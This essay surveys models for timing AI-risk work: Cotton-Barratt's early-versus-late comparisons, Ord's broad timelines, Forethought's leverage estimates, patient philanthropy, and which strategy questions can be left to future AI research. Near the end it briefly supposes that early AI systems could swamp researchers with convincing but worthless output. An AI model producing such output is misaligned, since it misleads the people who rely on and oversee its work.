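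In symbols, if x is the total amount of work, the chance of success is

k × ln(x) + a constant,

and one more unit of work raises it by k/x. The number k depends on how wide the range of possible difficulty is. Cotton-Barratt left it out of his simple model because it makes little difference. Even if the difficulty of one problem could span six tenfold steps and that of another only three, k would differ by a factor of two.

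The value of a little extra work is then p × n/r, where p is the chance of facing the scenario, n the relevance of today's work and r the total work before the deadline. Dividing the value for AI within twenty years ("soon") by the value for AI in twenty to seventy years ("later") gives

soon ÷ later = (p soon ÷ p later) × (n soon ÷ n later) × (r later ÷ r soon).

The last fraction is upside down because more work on a problem makes each extra hour less useful. With the median estimates of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, the answer is

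0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

They thought AI was four or five times as likely to arrive late as early. But today's work would be one and a half times as relevant to the early scenario as to the late one, which would eventually receive ten times as much work. So an extra hour aimed at the early scenario was worth about three times as much as an hour aimed at the late one.

### If work attracts more work

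The first model assumes that extra work today has no effect on how much other people do. In practice, a good paper can bring in new researchers, who write papers of their own. Cotton-Barratt's second model makes the opposite extreme assumption, that all growth happens this way. Under this assumption, if someone raises the total work done so far by 1 per cent, the total stays 1 per cent higher for good.

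Suppose people have done h units of work so far and the total grows at a rate g for the T years until AI arrives. They end up with h × e^(gT). If someone adds a small amount d today, they end up with (h + d) × e^(gT). The chance of success depends on the logarithm of the total, so it rises by

k × ln((h + d)/h) ≈ k × d/h.

T has dropped out. A late threat gives the extra work longer to multiply, but by then so much other work exists that each unit adds less, and the two effects cancel exactly. All that matters now is how likely each scenario is and how much work people have already done on it:

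soon ÷ later = (p soon ÷ p later) × (h later ÷ h soon) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

On this model, work aimed at the late scenario is about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at the early one. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that growth would level off at some point, so the model overstates the value of late-scenario work. The model also leaves out relevance. Including it at its median of 1.5 would bring the ratio to 0.99, almost exactly a tie.

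He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. That would make work on the two scenarios similar in value, so a very good opportunity in either one would be worth more than an average opportunity in the other.

Neither result shows whether it is better to do research or build capacity. The figure of 3.3 compares direct work on an early threat with direct work on a late one. Cotton-Barratt thought work on the late scenario was useful mainly for attracting more work, which is close to Ord's view. He was unsure how that compared with direct work on the early scenario.

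### How much the estimates varied

The medians come from a small group of researchers at one institute. Eight of them estimated the first ratio after discussing it, and five estimated each of the others without discussion.

| Ratio | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon ÷ later | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work by the deadline, later ÷ soon | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
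| Work done by 2015, later ÷ soon | 1 | 3 | 10 |

In the first model, multiplying the lowest answers gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153. Probably nobody held either combination of views, but as Cotton-Barratt noted, swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion.

The first model's result is a little more robust than this spread suggests. If the other two ratios stay at their medians, work on the early scenario is better whenever the late scenario will receive more than three times as much work in total, and four of the five researchers thought it would. In the second model, work on the early scenario is better only if people have already done more than 4.5 times as much work on the late one, and two of the five thought they had.

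Cotton-Barratt also warned that much depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the chance of success instead rose with the square root of total work, the value of each extra hour would fall more slowly as work accumulated. The tenfold difference in total work would then change that value by a factor of only about 3.2, and the first model would give 1.04 instead of 3.3.

Another reason he thought people were neglecting the early scenario was that nobody likes to look foolish. Someone might sensibly give AI a 1 per cent chance of arriving soon and spend twenty years preparing for it. If it doesn't arrive, as is 99 per cent likely, people will think the chance was obviously zero. But he also worried that if too many people visibly prepared for an early date and it passed without AI arriving, it could become harder to get anyone to listen to warnings about the more likely late one.

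### Sprint or marathon?

Early arrival looks much more likely now than it did in 2015. Cotton-Barratt's "soon" period runs to 2035. Ord's median date of 2038 is just outside it and Kokotajlo's median of 2030 is well inside, though their definitions of advanced AI are more demanding than "roughly human-level". Someone who now thinks the two periods are equally likely would replace the ratio of 0.22 with 1, which raises the first model's result to 15 and the second's to 3. This assumes the other ratios have not changed, which is doubtful because many more people have begun working on the problem since 2015.

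Forecasts also keep changing. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls recording a video about why experts had come to expect AGI later, but opinion swung back before he published it. Anyone who changed plans with every swing would never finish a five-year project.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends planning for the whole range of credible dates. He divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, which gives a 28 per cent chance that AI matching top experts at nearly every mental task arrives in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after and 24 per cent later. A planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65 per cent chance of being wrong.

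Ord's first recommendation is to hedge against the threat arriving early, when the world will be least prepared. That means giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little of this. A minister who hears that experts disagree may feel free to pick whichever date suits her. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord compares her to the mayor of a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The mayor needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts soon, because there would be no time to build anything. But she should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, so that the town doesn't waste the ten years if it gets them.

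People who already work on AI risk may have the opposite problem. Ord suspects that some of them have gone beyond hedging and are betting that advanced AI will arrive early, though he admits it is hard to know what everyone is working on. One reader of his essay disagreed, arguing that too few people are trying to delay advanced AI, and that those who study problems other than controlling it hardly ever ask how anyone would solve those problems if it came soon.

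### Projects that take five or ten years

Ord also recommends keeping some projects that take five to ten years to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. For example, he says he nearly didn't write *The Precipice* because he feared AGI was too close, and after it came out he believed there was no time for another book. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

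A book takes about five years to have an effect, counting the planning, the contract, the writing, the publisher's schedule and at least a year for people to read it. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at about 20 per cent, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of the expected value it would have if it were sure to come in time.

More generally, if q is the chance that the threat arrives before a slow project pays off, the slow project is better than a quick one when it would do more than

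1/(1 − q)

times as much good if finished in time. For Ord's book that is 1.25 times. Even if AI had an even chance of arriving first, the slow project would only have to be twice as good. As he told Wiblin, a project that would otherwise have ten or a hundred times the impact can easily absorb a loss of 20 or even 50 per cent.

This test assumes that the only disadvantage of slow projects is that they might finish too late. Ord agrees with Cotton-Barratt that direct work is probably worth more now because so few people are doing it, and he thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of being late. If this shortage made a quick research project worth three times as much now as later, his book would have to do 3.75 times as much good to be the better choice. Overall, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time.

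Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Ord, thinks most people should focus on early arrival. He gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50 per cent chance within five. But by the test above, replacing Ord's one in five chance with Greenblatt's one in two only raises the bar for a five-year project from 1.25 to 2. His other arguments matter more. He thinks people can target their work better in a world that resembles today's, and that early arrival is more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce. He also expects preparations for early AI to be fairly useful if it comes late, whereas preparations for late AI tend to be less useful if it comes early.

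That last argument can justify preparing for the less likely case. Suppose a quick project does 10 units of good if AI comes soon and 6 if it comes late, while a slow project does 1 unit if AI comes soon and 10 if it comes late. The quick project is better on average if the chance of early arrival is above 31 per cent. But if the slow project would do 30 units in the late case, that chance has to be above 73 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Ord and Greenblatt could perhaps agree on the date and still give opposite advice, because they expect the best slow projects to do different amounts of good.

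### Does early arrival offer more leverage?

In a Forethought research note of January 2026, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor questioned the common claim that preparing for an early threat has more leverage because fewer people are doing it and the danger is greater. They asked how much a person could achieve if AI took over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each case was.

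They separated two ways of improving the long-term future. One is to reduce the risk that AI takes control from humanity. The value of doing that is

(reduction in the risk of takeover) × (value of the future if there is no takeover).

The other is to make the future better in case humanity keeps control, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. The value of that is

(improvement in the future) × (chance of avoiding takeover).

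Most arguments about early and late dates cover only the first factor in each line. A safety researcher achieves less by helping to avoid a takeover in 2027 if avoiding it would probably just lead to a dictatorship.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover. They treated this as the chance of getting past four dangers in turn, and estimated the chance of getting past each one assuming things had gone well until then.

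| Chance of success | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power does not end up with a tiny group | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have influence | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can reach agreements | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
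| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16. This narrows the gap between 2035 and 2045 but leaves 2035 ahead.)

Taylor's values are several times higher than MacAskill's, but only the ratios between dates matter here, and they roughly agree on those. Both rate 2035 best, about 30 to 50 per cent above 2027. They worry that very fast progress in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power. They expect China to have much more influence over advanced AI by 2045, and they think extreme concentration of power is more likely under an authoritarian government.

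Someone trying to prevent a takeover therefore has more leverage in the 2027 case only if she could reduce the risk by 30 to 50 per cent more than in the 2035 case. For example, if she could cut the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case, she would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. Many of them already know people at the leading AI companies, and few others could help in time. Funders probably don't meet it. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, which is too short to train researchers or start organisations. With more time, a funder can scale up gradually and may later be able to pay for AI systems to do research alongside people. So the note advises funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035, and people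 who want to improve a future without takeover to focus on dates more than ten years away.

The advice for researchers and funders rests on what each can do quickly, so it would hold even if the table were badly wrong. This matters because Taylor and MacAskill describe many of the numbers as guesses whose reasoning they can't spell out. They initially expected later dates to look best, and they admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 first. A correction of 30 to 50 per cent is also small compared with the disagreements among Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, whose highest estimates were between six and 21 times their lowest.

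The decision depends on how likely each date is, as well as on leverage. Suppose a researcher would achieve twice as much if AI came in 2027 as if it came in 2035, but thinks 2035 is four times as likely. She should prepare for 2035, unless the same work would help in both cases. Some of it would, since people who do urgent research now can move on to other problems if AI turns out to be further away. But according to Forethought, recruiting students, backing candidates for junior political office and building up AI safety research in China are all worth much more if AI comes late, and people can't put them off until they know that it will.

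### Ord's 2014 advice in hindsight

In 2014 Ord recommended that people spend more of the next decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and turn more towards research on specific risks in the decades after that. That decade ended in 2024. Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet tell whether the capacity will be enough, but parts of the advice can be checked.

He was right about nearsightedness. Transformers appeared three years after his essay, so technical work tailored to the systems of 2014 would soon have become outdated.

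Growth also worked, at least in the cases Ord describes. AI governance became a sizeable field, and many of the people he meets who work on the biggest risks credit *The Precipice*. Ord was a participant and chose these successes himself, but AI governance is a good example of what he had in mind. In 2014 nobody could have written useful rules for chatbots, but people who spent the following years learning how to regulate AI were available when governments wanted them.

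He handled the date less well. He based his horizon on survey medians, the earlier of which was 2040. That median implies a 50% chance that the threat comes before 2040, but the essay had no separate plan for that case. *Broad Timelines* warns against planning around a single number like this.

The omission probably did not make the advice wrong. Cotton-Barratt's median ratio of 0.22 implies about an 18 per cent chance of AI within twenty years, assuming it came within seventy. If that chance was spread evenly, there was about a 9 per cent chance of AI in the first ten years. By the reasoning Ord now applies to his books, a ten-year programme of capacity building would have kept about 91 per cent of its value, a smaller loss than he accepts for a new book today. Having a few more people do urgent technical work would have been a sensible hedge, but focusing mainly on capacity building was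 reasonable given what people knew then.

He seems to have been too pessimistic about some early research. During the decade he set aside for building capacity, safety researchers first tried training AI on human preferences with video games and simulated robots, and the same method later worked on language models. Early technical work could evidently remain useful after a complete change in the type of AI, though whether this work made the world safer is as disputed as the effect of capacity building.

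Ord also treated money, supporters and influence as fairly interchangeable resources. Founders and grantmakers are now in short supply, so his advice would have been better if it had put more weight on training them.

The length of the capacity phase is still reasonable under newer forecasts. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates, recruiters should switch to direct work ten to four years before the threat, under the earlier rule. That is between 2028 and 2034 if AI arrives in 2038, and between 2020 and 2026 if it arrives in 2030. Ord's switch in 2024 would have been a few years early for a 2038 arrival and about right for 2030.

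The expected date of the threat matters more for people joining the field now than it did in 2014, when both 2030 and 2038 were far enough away that recruiting came first. By the same rule, a newcomer in 2026 who trusts Kokotajlo's median should go straight into direct work, while one who trusts Ord's could still spend two to eight years recruiting.

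## What should be left to people who come later?

Anyone who recruits or saves instead of doing direct work leaves some of the most important decisions to other people. Ord wanted to defer them for a decade or two. Some philanthropists would defer them for centuries, while some AI researchers would leave most of the hard questions to AI systems that might exist in five years.

### Patient philanthropy

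The economist Philip Trammell argues that donors who care about the distant future should often invest their money instead of giving it away now, an approach known as patient philanthropy. He reasons that most people are impatient and want a reward for putting off spending, which interest rates reflect. A donor who cares equally about people at all times can collect that reward without minding the delay.

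In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) defend this attitude with a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from it in a hundred years. They think that, all else being equal, you should clearly save the two. They accept that a pound may be worth less later, because people will probably be richer, but they don't accept that pain matters less because it comes later.

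MacAskill (2020) calculates in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that money invested at 5 per cent a year after inflation would grow to 17,000 times its original value in 200 years. But the money might never do any good, because a government could seize it (expropriation), later trustees could want something different (value drift), or a catastrophe could leave nobody to help.

If these dangers together give a fund a 2 per cent chance of losing everything each year, its average value grows by a factor of 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029 a year.

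| Years | Growth if the fund survives | Chance of survival | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11-fold | 36% | 4-fold |
| 100 | 132-fold | 13% | 17-fold |
| 200 | 17,000-fold | 1.8% | 304-fold |

Waiting increases the average size of the fund as long as the yearly risk is below about 4.8 per cent. But the 304-fold average increase depends entirely on a 1.8 per cent chance of a gigantic fund, and in the other 98 per cent of cases the donor achieves nothing.

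A gigantic fund would also run out of good opportunities. If the good it does rises with the square root of the amount spent, 17,000 times as much money does only about 130 times as much good. On average, counting the cases where the fund fails, waiting 200 years then does 2.3 times as much good as spending today, not 304 times.

Other people's wealth grows too. MacAskill notes that if the fund's return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, its share of that economy grows only sevenfold in 200 years. This share matters more to a donor who wants political influence, because she has to compete with everyone else's money. If the fund also has a 2 per cent chance of being lost each year, her average share after 200 years is about an eighth of what she started with.

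When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for loans to young tradesmen. He asked the cities to keep the funds going for 200 years, with a large withdrawal halfway, and expected each to reach more than £4 million. In 1990 Boston had about $5 million and Philadelphia about $2 million, much less than he had hoped even before allowing for inflation. Both funds survived, but that is partly why people tell the story, so they may not be typical of funds meant to last that long.

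### Will later people spend it better?

Later donors may also know more. MacAskill defines the influence of a period as the expected good that a given amount of money does if people spend it directly in that period. In Trammell's model, how much good a donor does depends on influence, how much she spends and how quickly the returns diminish.

On this definition, people have little influence if they can't see their opportunities. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had great leverage, because she could have shaped the entire human future, but almost no accuracy, because she had no way of knowing this. Giving her more resources would have achieved nothing special.

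In one of MacAskill's examples, a donor has a 60 per cent chance of making the right decision about how to spend some money, while a later person would have an 80 per cent chance. If the right decision does 1 unit of good and the wrong one does none, passing the money on raises its expected value from 0.6 to 0.8. If the money earns no interest and has a 2 per cent chance of being lost each year, that advantage disappears after about 14 years. A donor therefore can't assume that better knowledge will justify waiting indefinitely.

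MacAskill also argues from history. Well-educated Europeans in 1600 didn't know about most of the extinction risks they faced, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and could have done nothing about them anyway. They would have done more good by passing their money on to us. If knowledge and opportunities keep growing, we should expect our successors to be better placed than we are.

The main reply is that some periods may be far more influential than others. On the "time of perils" view, named after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity can already destroy itself but is not yet wise enough, or spread across enough planets, to be safe. On the "value lock-in" view, some technology, most likely advanced AI, will soon let the people or machines that control it fix their values permanently. If either view is right, money that arrives in 200 years will probably be too late.

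MacAskill thinks we should be very suspicious of the idea that we live at the most influential time. If there are a trillion trillion people to come, the chance that we are among the million most influential, before we look at any evidence, is about the same as that of dealing three royal flushes in a row. Even with only a hundred trillion people, it is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about three million times as strong as a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance. He argues that we have more likely made a mistake in our reasoning.

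But a donor doesn't have to compare herself with a trillion trillion people, because she can't send money to most of them. At a 2 per cent yearly risk of loss, her fund has only an even chance of lasting 34 years. MacAskill answers a version of this objection by saying that we are still unlikely to be living at the best time in the next thousand years. That is true, but the starting odds are much less extreme. Any particular decade has a one in a hundred chance of being the most influential of the next hundred decades, and ordinary evidence can overcome those odds.

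A donor can also act on the chance that the present is unusually influential without thinking it likely. One participant in a discussion of *Rule high stakes in, not out*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that we can't rule out that we live at the hinge of history, and that the stakes would be high enough to justify acting on that possibility. Another agreed that missing such a period would be worse than a false alarm, but thought that some patient philanthropy might still be justified in case the hinge comes later.

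Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a pound spent now does 50 times as much good as one spent in 200 years, and a 90 per cent chance that the timing makes no difference. On average, a pound spent now would then do 5.9 times as much good. That is more than the 2.3 times gained by waiting if returns follow the square root, but far less than 304. The choice can therefore depend as much on how quickly extra money loses its usefulness as on whether we live at a special time.

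Greaves and colleagues suggest a compromise in the form of a fund that would pay out only when a good opportunity to shape the long-term future appears. One example they give is the period before advanced AI comes into wide use. The trustees would have to decide whether that period has already begun, and they could easily wait too long.

### Spending before a deadline

A donor worried about AI has much less time to earn compound interest. Money growing at 5 per cent a year becomes 1.8 times as large in twelve years, roughly the wait until Ord's median date, and it may be worth nothing after an AI catastrophe.

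Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model of this problem. One imaginary funder controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year she can spend some on safety research and some on influence over the people developing AI, and she invests the rest. Her money M changes at the rate

M′ = r × M − (spending on research) − (spending on influence),

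where r is the rate at which it grows. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a lot, then little again. The model weights that chance by the probability that AI arrives in each year, and looks for the spending plan that gives the highest total.

Doubling spending in one year doesn't double progress. Cook guessed that it would produce 23 per cent more research and 15 per cent more influence, which favours steady spending over a last-minute rush. He also guessed that influence loses half its value in about three years, as some AI companies overtake others, and research loses 3 per cent of its value a year. Money grows by 20 per cent a year at first, because new donors join, and later by 8.5 per cent.

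The model recommends the following average spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital each year:

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5 to 6.5% |

All of these rates are higher than the 3 per cent or less that Cook and Corlouer thought funders were actually spending. A funder should spend more slowly if AI is expected later, and the date matters most if the problem is hard. If the problem is hard and AI is expected in 2030, she should spend quickly. If it is expected in 2050, she can save until she has enough to reach the steep part of the curve, where extra preparation makes the most difference.

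They also compared the best plan with spending 4 per cent a year indefinitely. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best plan raised the chance of success by at least 39 per cent if the median date was 2030, but by only 12 per cent if it was 2050. (These are relative increases, so a 39 per cent improvement would turn a 20 per cent chance into about 28 per cent.) For a hard problem with a median date of 2050, the gain was under 2 per cent, so even a badly timed plan would lose little.

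In 2022 the model's 2030 and 2040 dates were eight and 18 years away. Ord's median of 2038 is now 12 years away, so someone who accepts it might infer a spending rate between 12 and 30 per cent for a problem of medium difficulty. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 is four years away and would suggest spending even faster. These estimates are rough because the amounts of money, research and influence have all changed since 2022.

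Saving some money for an emergency still makes sense in the model. If funders received six months' warning that advanced AI was about to arrive and could spend a tenth of their money in that time, their chance of success would be 36 per cent higher than without warning. Surprisingly, expecting a warning also raised the recommended rate of spending before it came.

The precise rates deserve little trust. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The model also largely ignores research that other people would pay for anyway. He and Corlouer think this is probably its biggest weakness, especially if AI arrives late. If outsiders do most of the necessary research, the funder's timing hardly matters.

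Money in the model also grows smoothly, with no sudden losses. Cook's estimate of the money available included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, more than half of the wealth he attributed to effective altruist donors. The essay came out on 24 October 2022, and Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed the next month. A funder who takes that kind of loss into account has another reason to spend sooner.

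### Questions with a deadline

People can leave their successors research questions as well as money. According to *Superintelligence 29*, Bostrom suggests thinking of a discovery as something that makes information arrive earlier than it otherwise would. A mathematician who proves a theorem in 2030 that someone else would have proved in 2050 gives the world the result twenty years early. If nobody has a use for the theorem before 2050, those twenty years are worth very little.

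Bostrom thinks many questions in mathematics and philosophy can wait, and that later people or machines will probably be better at answering them. But an engineer needs to know whether an AI system is safe before she switches it on, and even a good answer may be useless if it comes a year later.

Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar (2026) apply this idea to research on AI strategy in *Which questions can't we punt?* ("punt" means put off). There are more open questions than researchers can answer now, but AI systems may soon do much of the research. The paper's guess is that capacity for this research will reach a hundred times today's level in about five years, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 15 years.

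If returns to work are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt also assumed in his earlier models, an extra hour of work on a question is worth 1/x, where x is the total work done on it. If AI raises that total a hundredfold before anyone needs the answer, an hour of research today is worth only a hundredth as much as it would be without the later work. Vaintrob and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating on decisions people must make before that happens.

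They would postpone designing laws for superintelligent agents or working out how to divide up the galaxies, because researchers can't yet tell what kind of world those laws would apply to and may have better help later. But some of a legal system's checks on power may stop working once AI does much of the government's work, and people have to predict and repair those failures beforehand.

If a question will matter mainly after AI has transformed research, they would start by assuming it can wait and look for reasons to make an exception. They still advise spending a little time on a first answer, in case that assumption is wrong.

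### What if the help doesn't come?

Ord was the first to reply to the essay. He accepted the argument for cases in which we know that a hundred times as much work will come in time, but doubted that we often know this. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of that much extra work and a 50 per cent chance of hardly any. An hour of work today then has

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505

of the value it would have if no help were coming. The prospect of later help has only halved its value. With a 90 per cent chance of help, the figure is 0.109, or about a tenth.

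Even if the prospect of later help halves a project's value, that often doesn't change whether it is the best choice. A researcher may have an idea about a late-stage question that is three times as good as anything she could do on an urgent one, so it would still be better after its value was halved. Ord therefore treats the prospect of later help as one factor among several when choosing a topic, rather than as a reason to rule a topic out.

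The same reasoning suggests how a whole field might divide its work. If x is the amount of work a question gets and q is the chance that later research won't make that work redundant, an extra hour on the question is worth roughly q/x. The best division makes an extra hour worth the same on every question, so the work on each should be proportional to q. Ord concludes that a question with a 50 per cent chance of redundancy should get half as much work as an equally important urgent one, and one with a 90 per cent chance a tenth as much.

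If 100 researchers were split between two equally important questions, 67 would work on the urgent question and 33 on the other in the first case, and 91 and nine in the second. Even nine researchers could do considerably more than produce a quick first answer.

This division assumes logarithmic returns, but people sometimes know more than that about how difficult a problem is. For example, raising the budget for a new vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would hardly help stop a pandemic, because neither sum could pay for billions of doses.

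Ord acknowledged that his example allows only for overwhelming help or almost none, and wasn't sure how best to relax that. One simple way is to average 1/m over the possibilities, where m is the factor by which later work multiplies the total. If later work is equally likely to leave the total unchanged, multiply it by ten or multiply it by a hundred, today's work keeps (1 + 0.1 + 0.01)/3 = 37 per cent of its value. Nine-tenths of that comes from the case in which no later work is done.

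Someone who works on a late-stage question now should therefore make the work useful to people who have to manage without much AI help. Cotton-Barratt made a similar point in his answer to Ord. He agreed with the arithmetic but thought researchers should picture the futures in which AI fails to help in time and ask how much they could achieve there, instead of just discounting a topic. He expected those futures to be worse but was unsure whether people today had more leverage over them. It might be better still to make such futures less likely by building AI tools for strategic research early.

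They also disagreed about how confident anyone can be that help will come. Cotton-Barratt thought the chance could easily be more than 90 per cent for some questions. He suggested that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would be much better at thinking about space strategy by the time anyone went to the Moon. He expected people to build useful research tools before AI had its most radical effects.

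Ord still thought that few questions would pass 90 per cent. The best tools might exist but be unavailable to outsiders. AI might become excellent at engineering well before it was any good at philosophy. Researchers might also need an answer years before the decision, because persuading people takes time. This last problem seems especially hard for Cotton-Barratt's view, since faster research doesn't make a parliament or the public change its mind any faster.

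### Work that can't wait

Whether a task can wait depends on how long all of its steps take, including those that come after the research. Suppose a country wants sensors that detect new diseases, which need four years of research and three years of construction. If a pandemic is coming in eight years, the country has one year to spare. If AI will have finished the research five years from now, the country can leave the research to AI, but any delay in research or construction will then make the sensors too late. If AI finishes a year late, for example, only two years will remain for the three years of construction.

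Training inspectors and building a political coalition involve similar delays. Fundamental research can also be hard to postpone if it requires many steps that each depend on the one before. Vaintrob and colleagues give this as a reason to start studying early how people could live alongside far more capable AI systems, even though the answers may not matter for a long time.

Other tasks can't wait because people will otherwise settle the matter by default. The first laws and customs for dealing with AI systems that might have feelings could last long after researchers understand those systems better. A provisional rule that is easy to change would leave more for later people to decide. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes economist Robin Hanson's broader warning about plans to postpone humanity's biggest choices while people think them over. Many small choices, each apparently reversible,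 can add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Hanson thinks that preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war.

People who plan to rely on later research also have to make sure they can trust it. Vaintrob and colleagues worry that early AI systems could overwhelm researchers with convincing but worthless work. Experts can check an AI's answers more easily if they have already tried to answer some of the questions themselves, just as an employer finds it easier to hire for a job she knows how to do.

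*What would adults in the room know about AI risk?* adds that there may be questions people should answer themselves, even if an AI could answer them well. For example, the fact that an AI might one day be the best judge of whether a reactor design is safe doesn't mean people should let it decide how much power to give AI.
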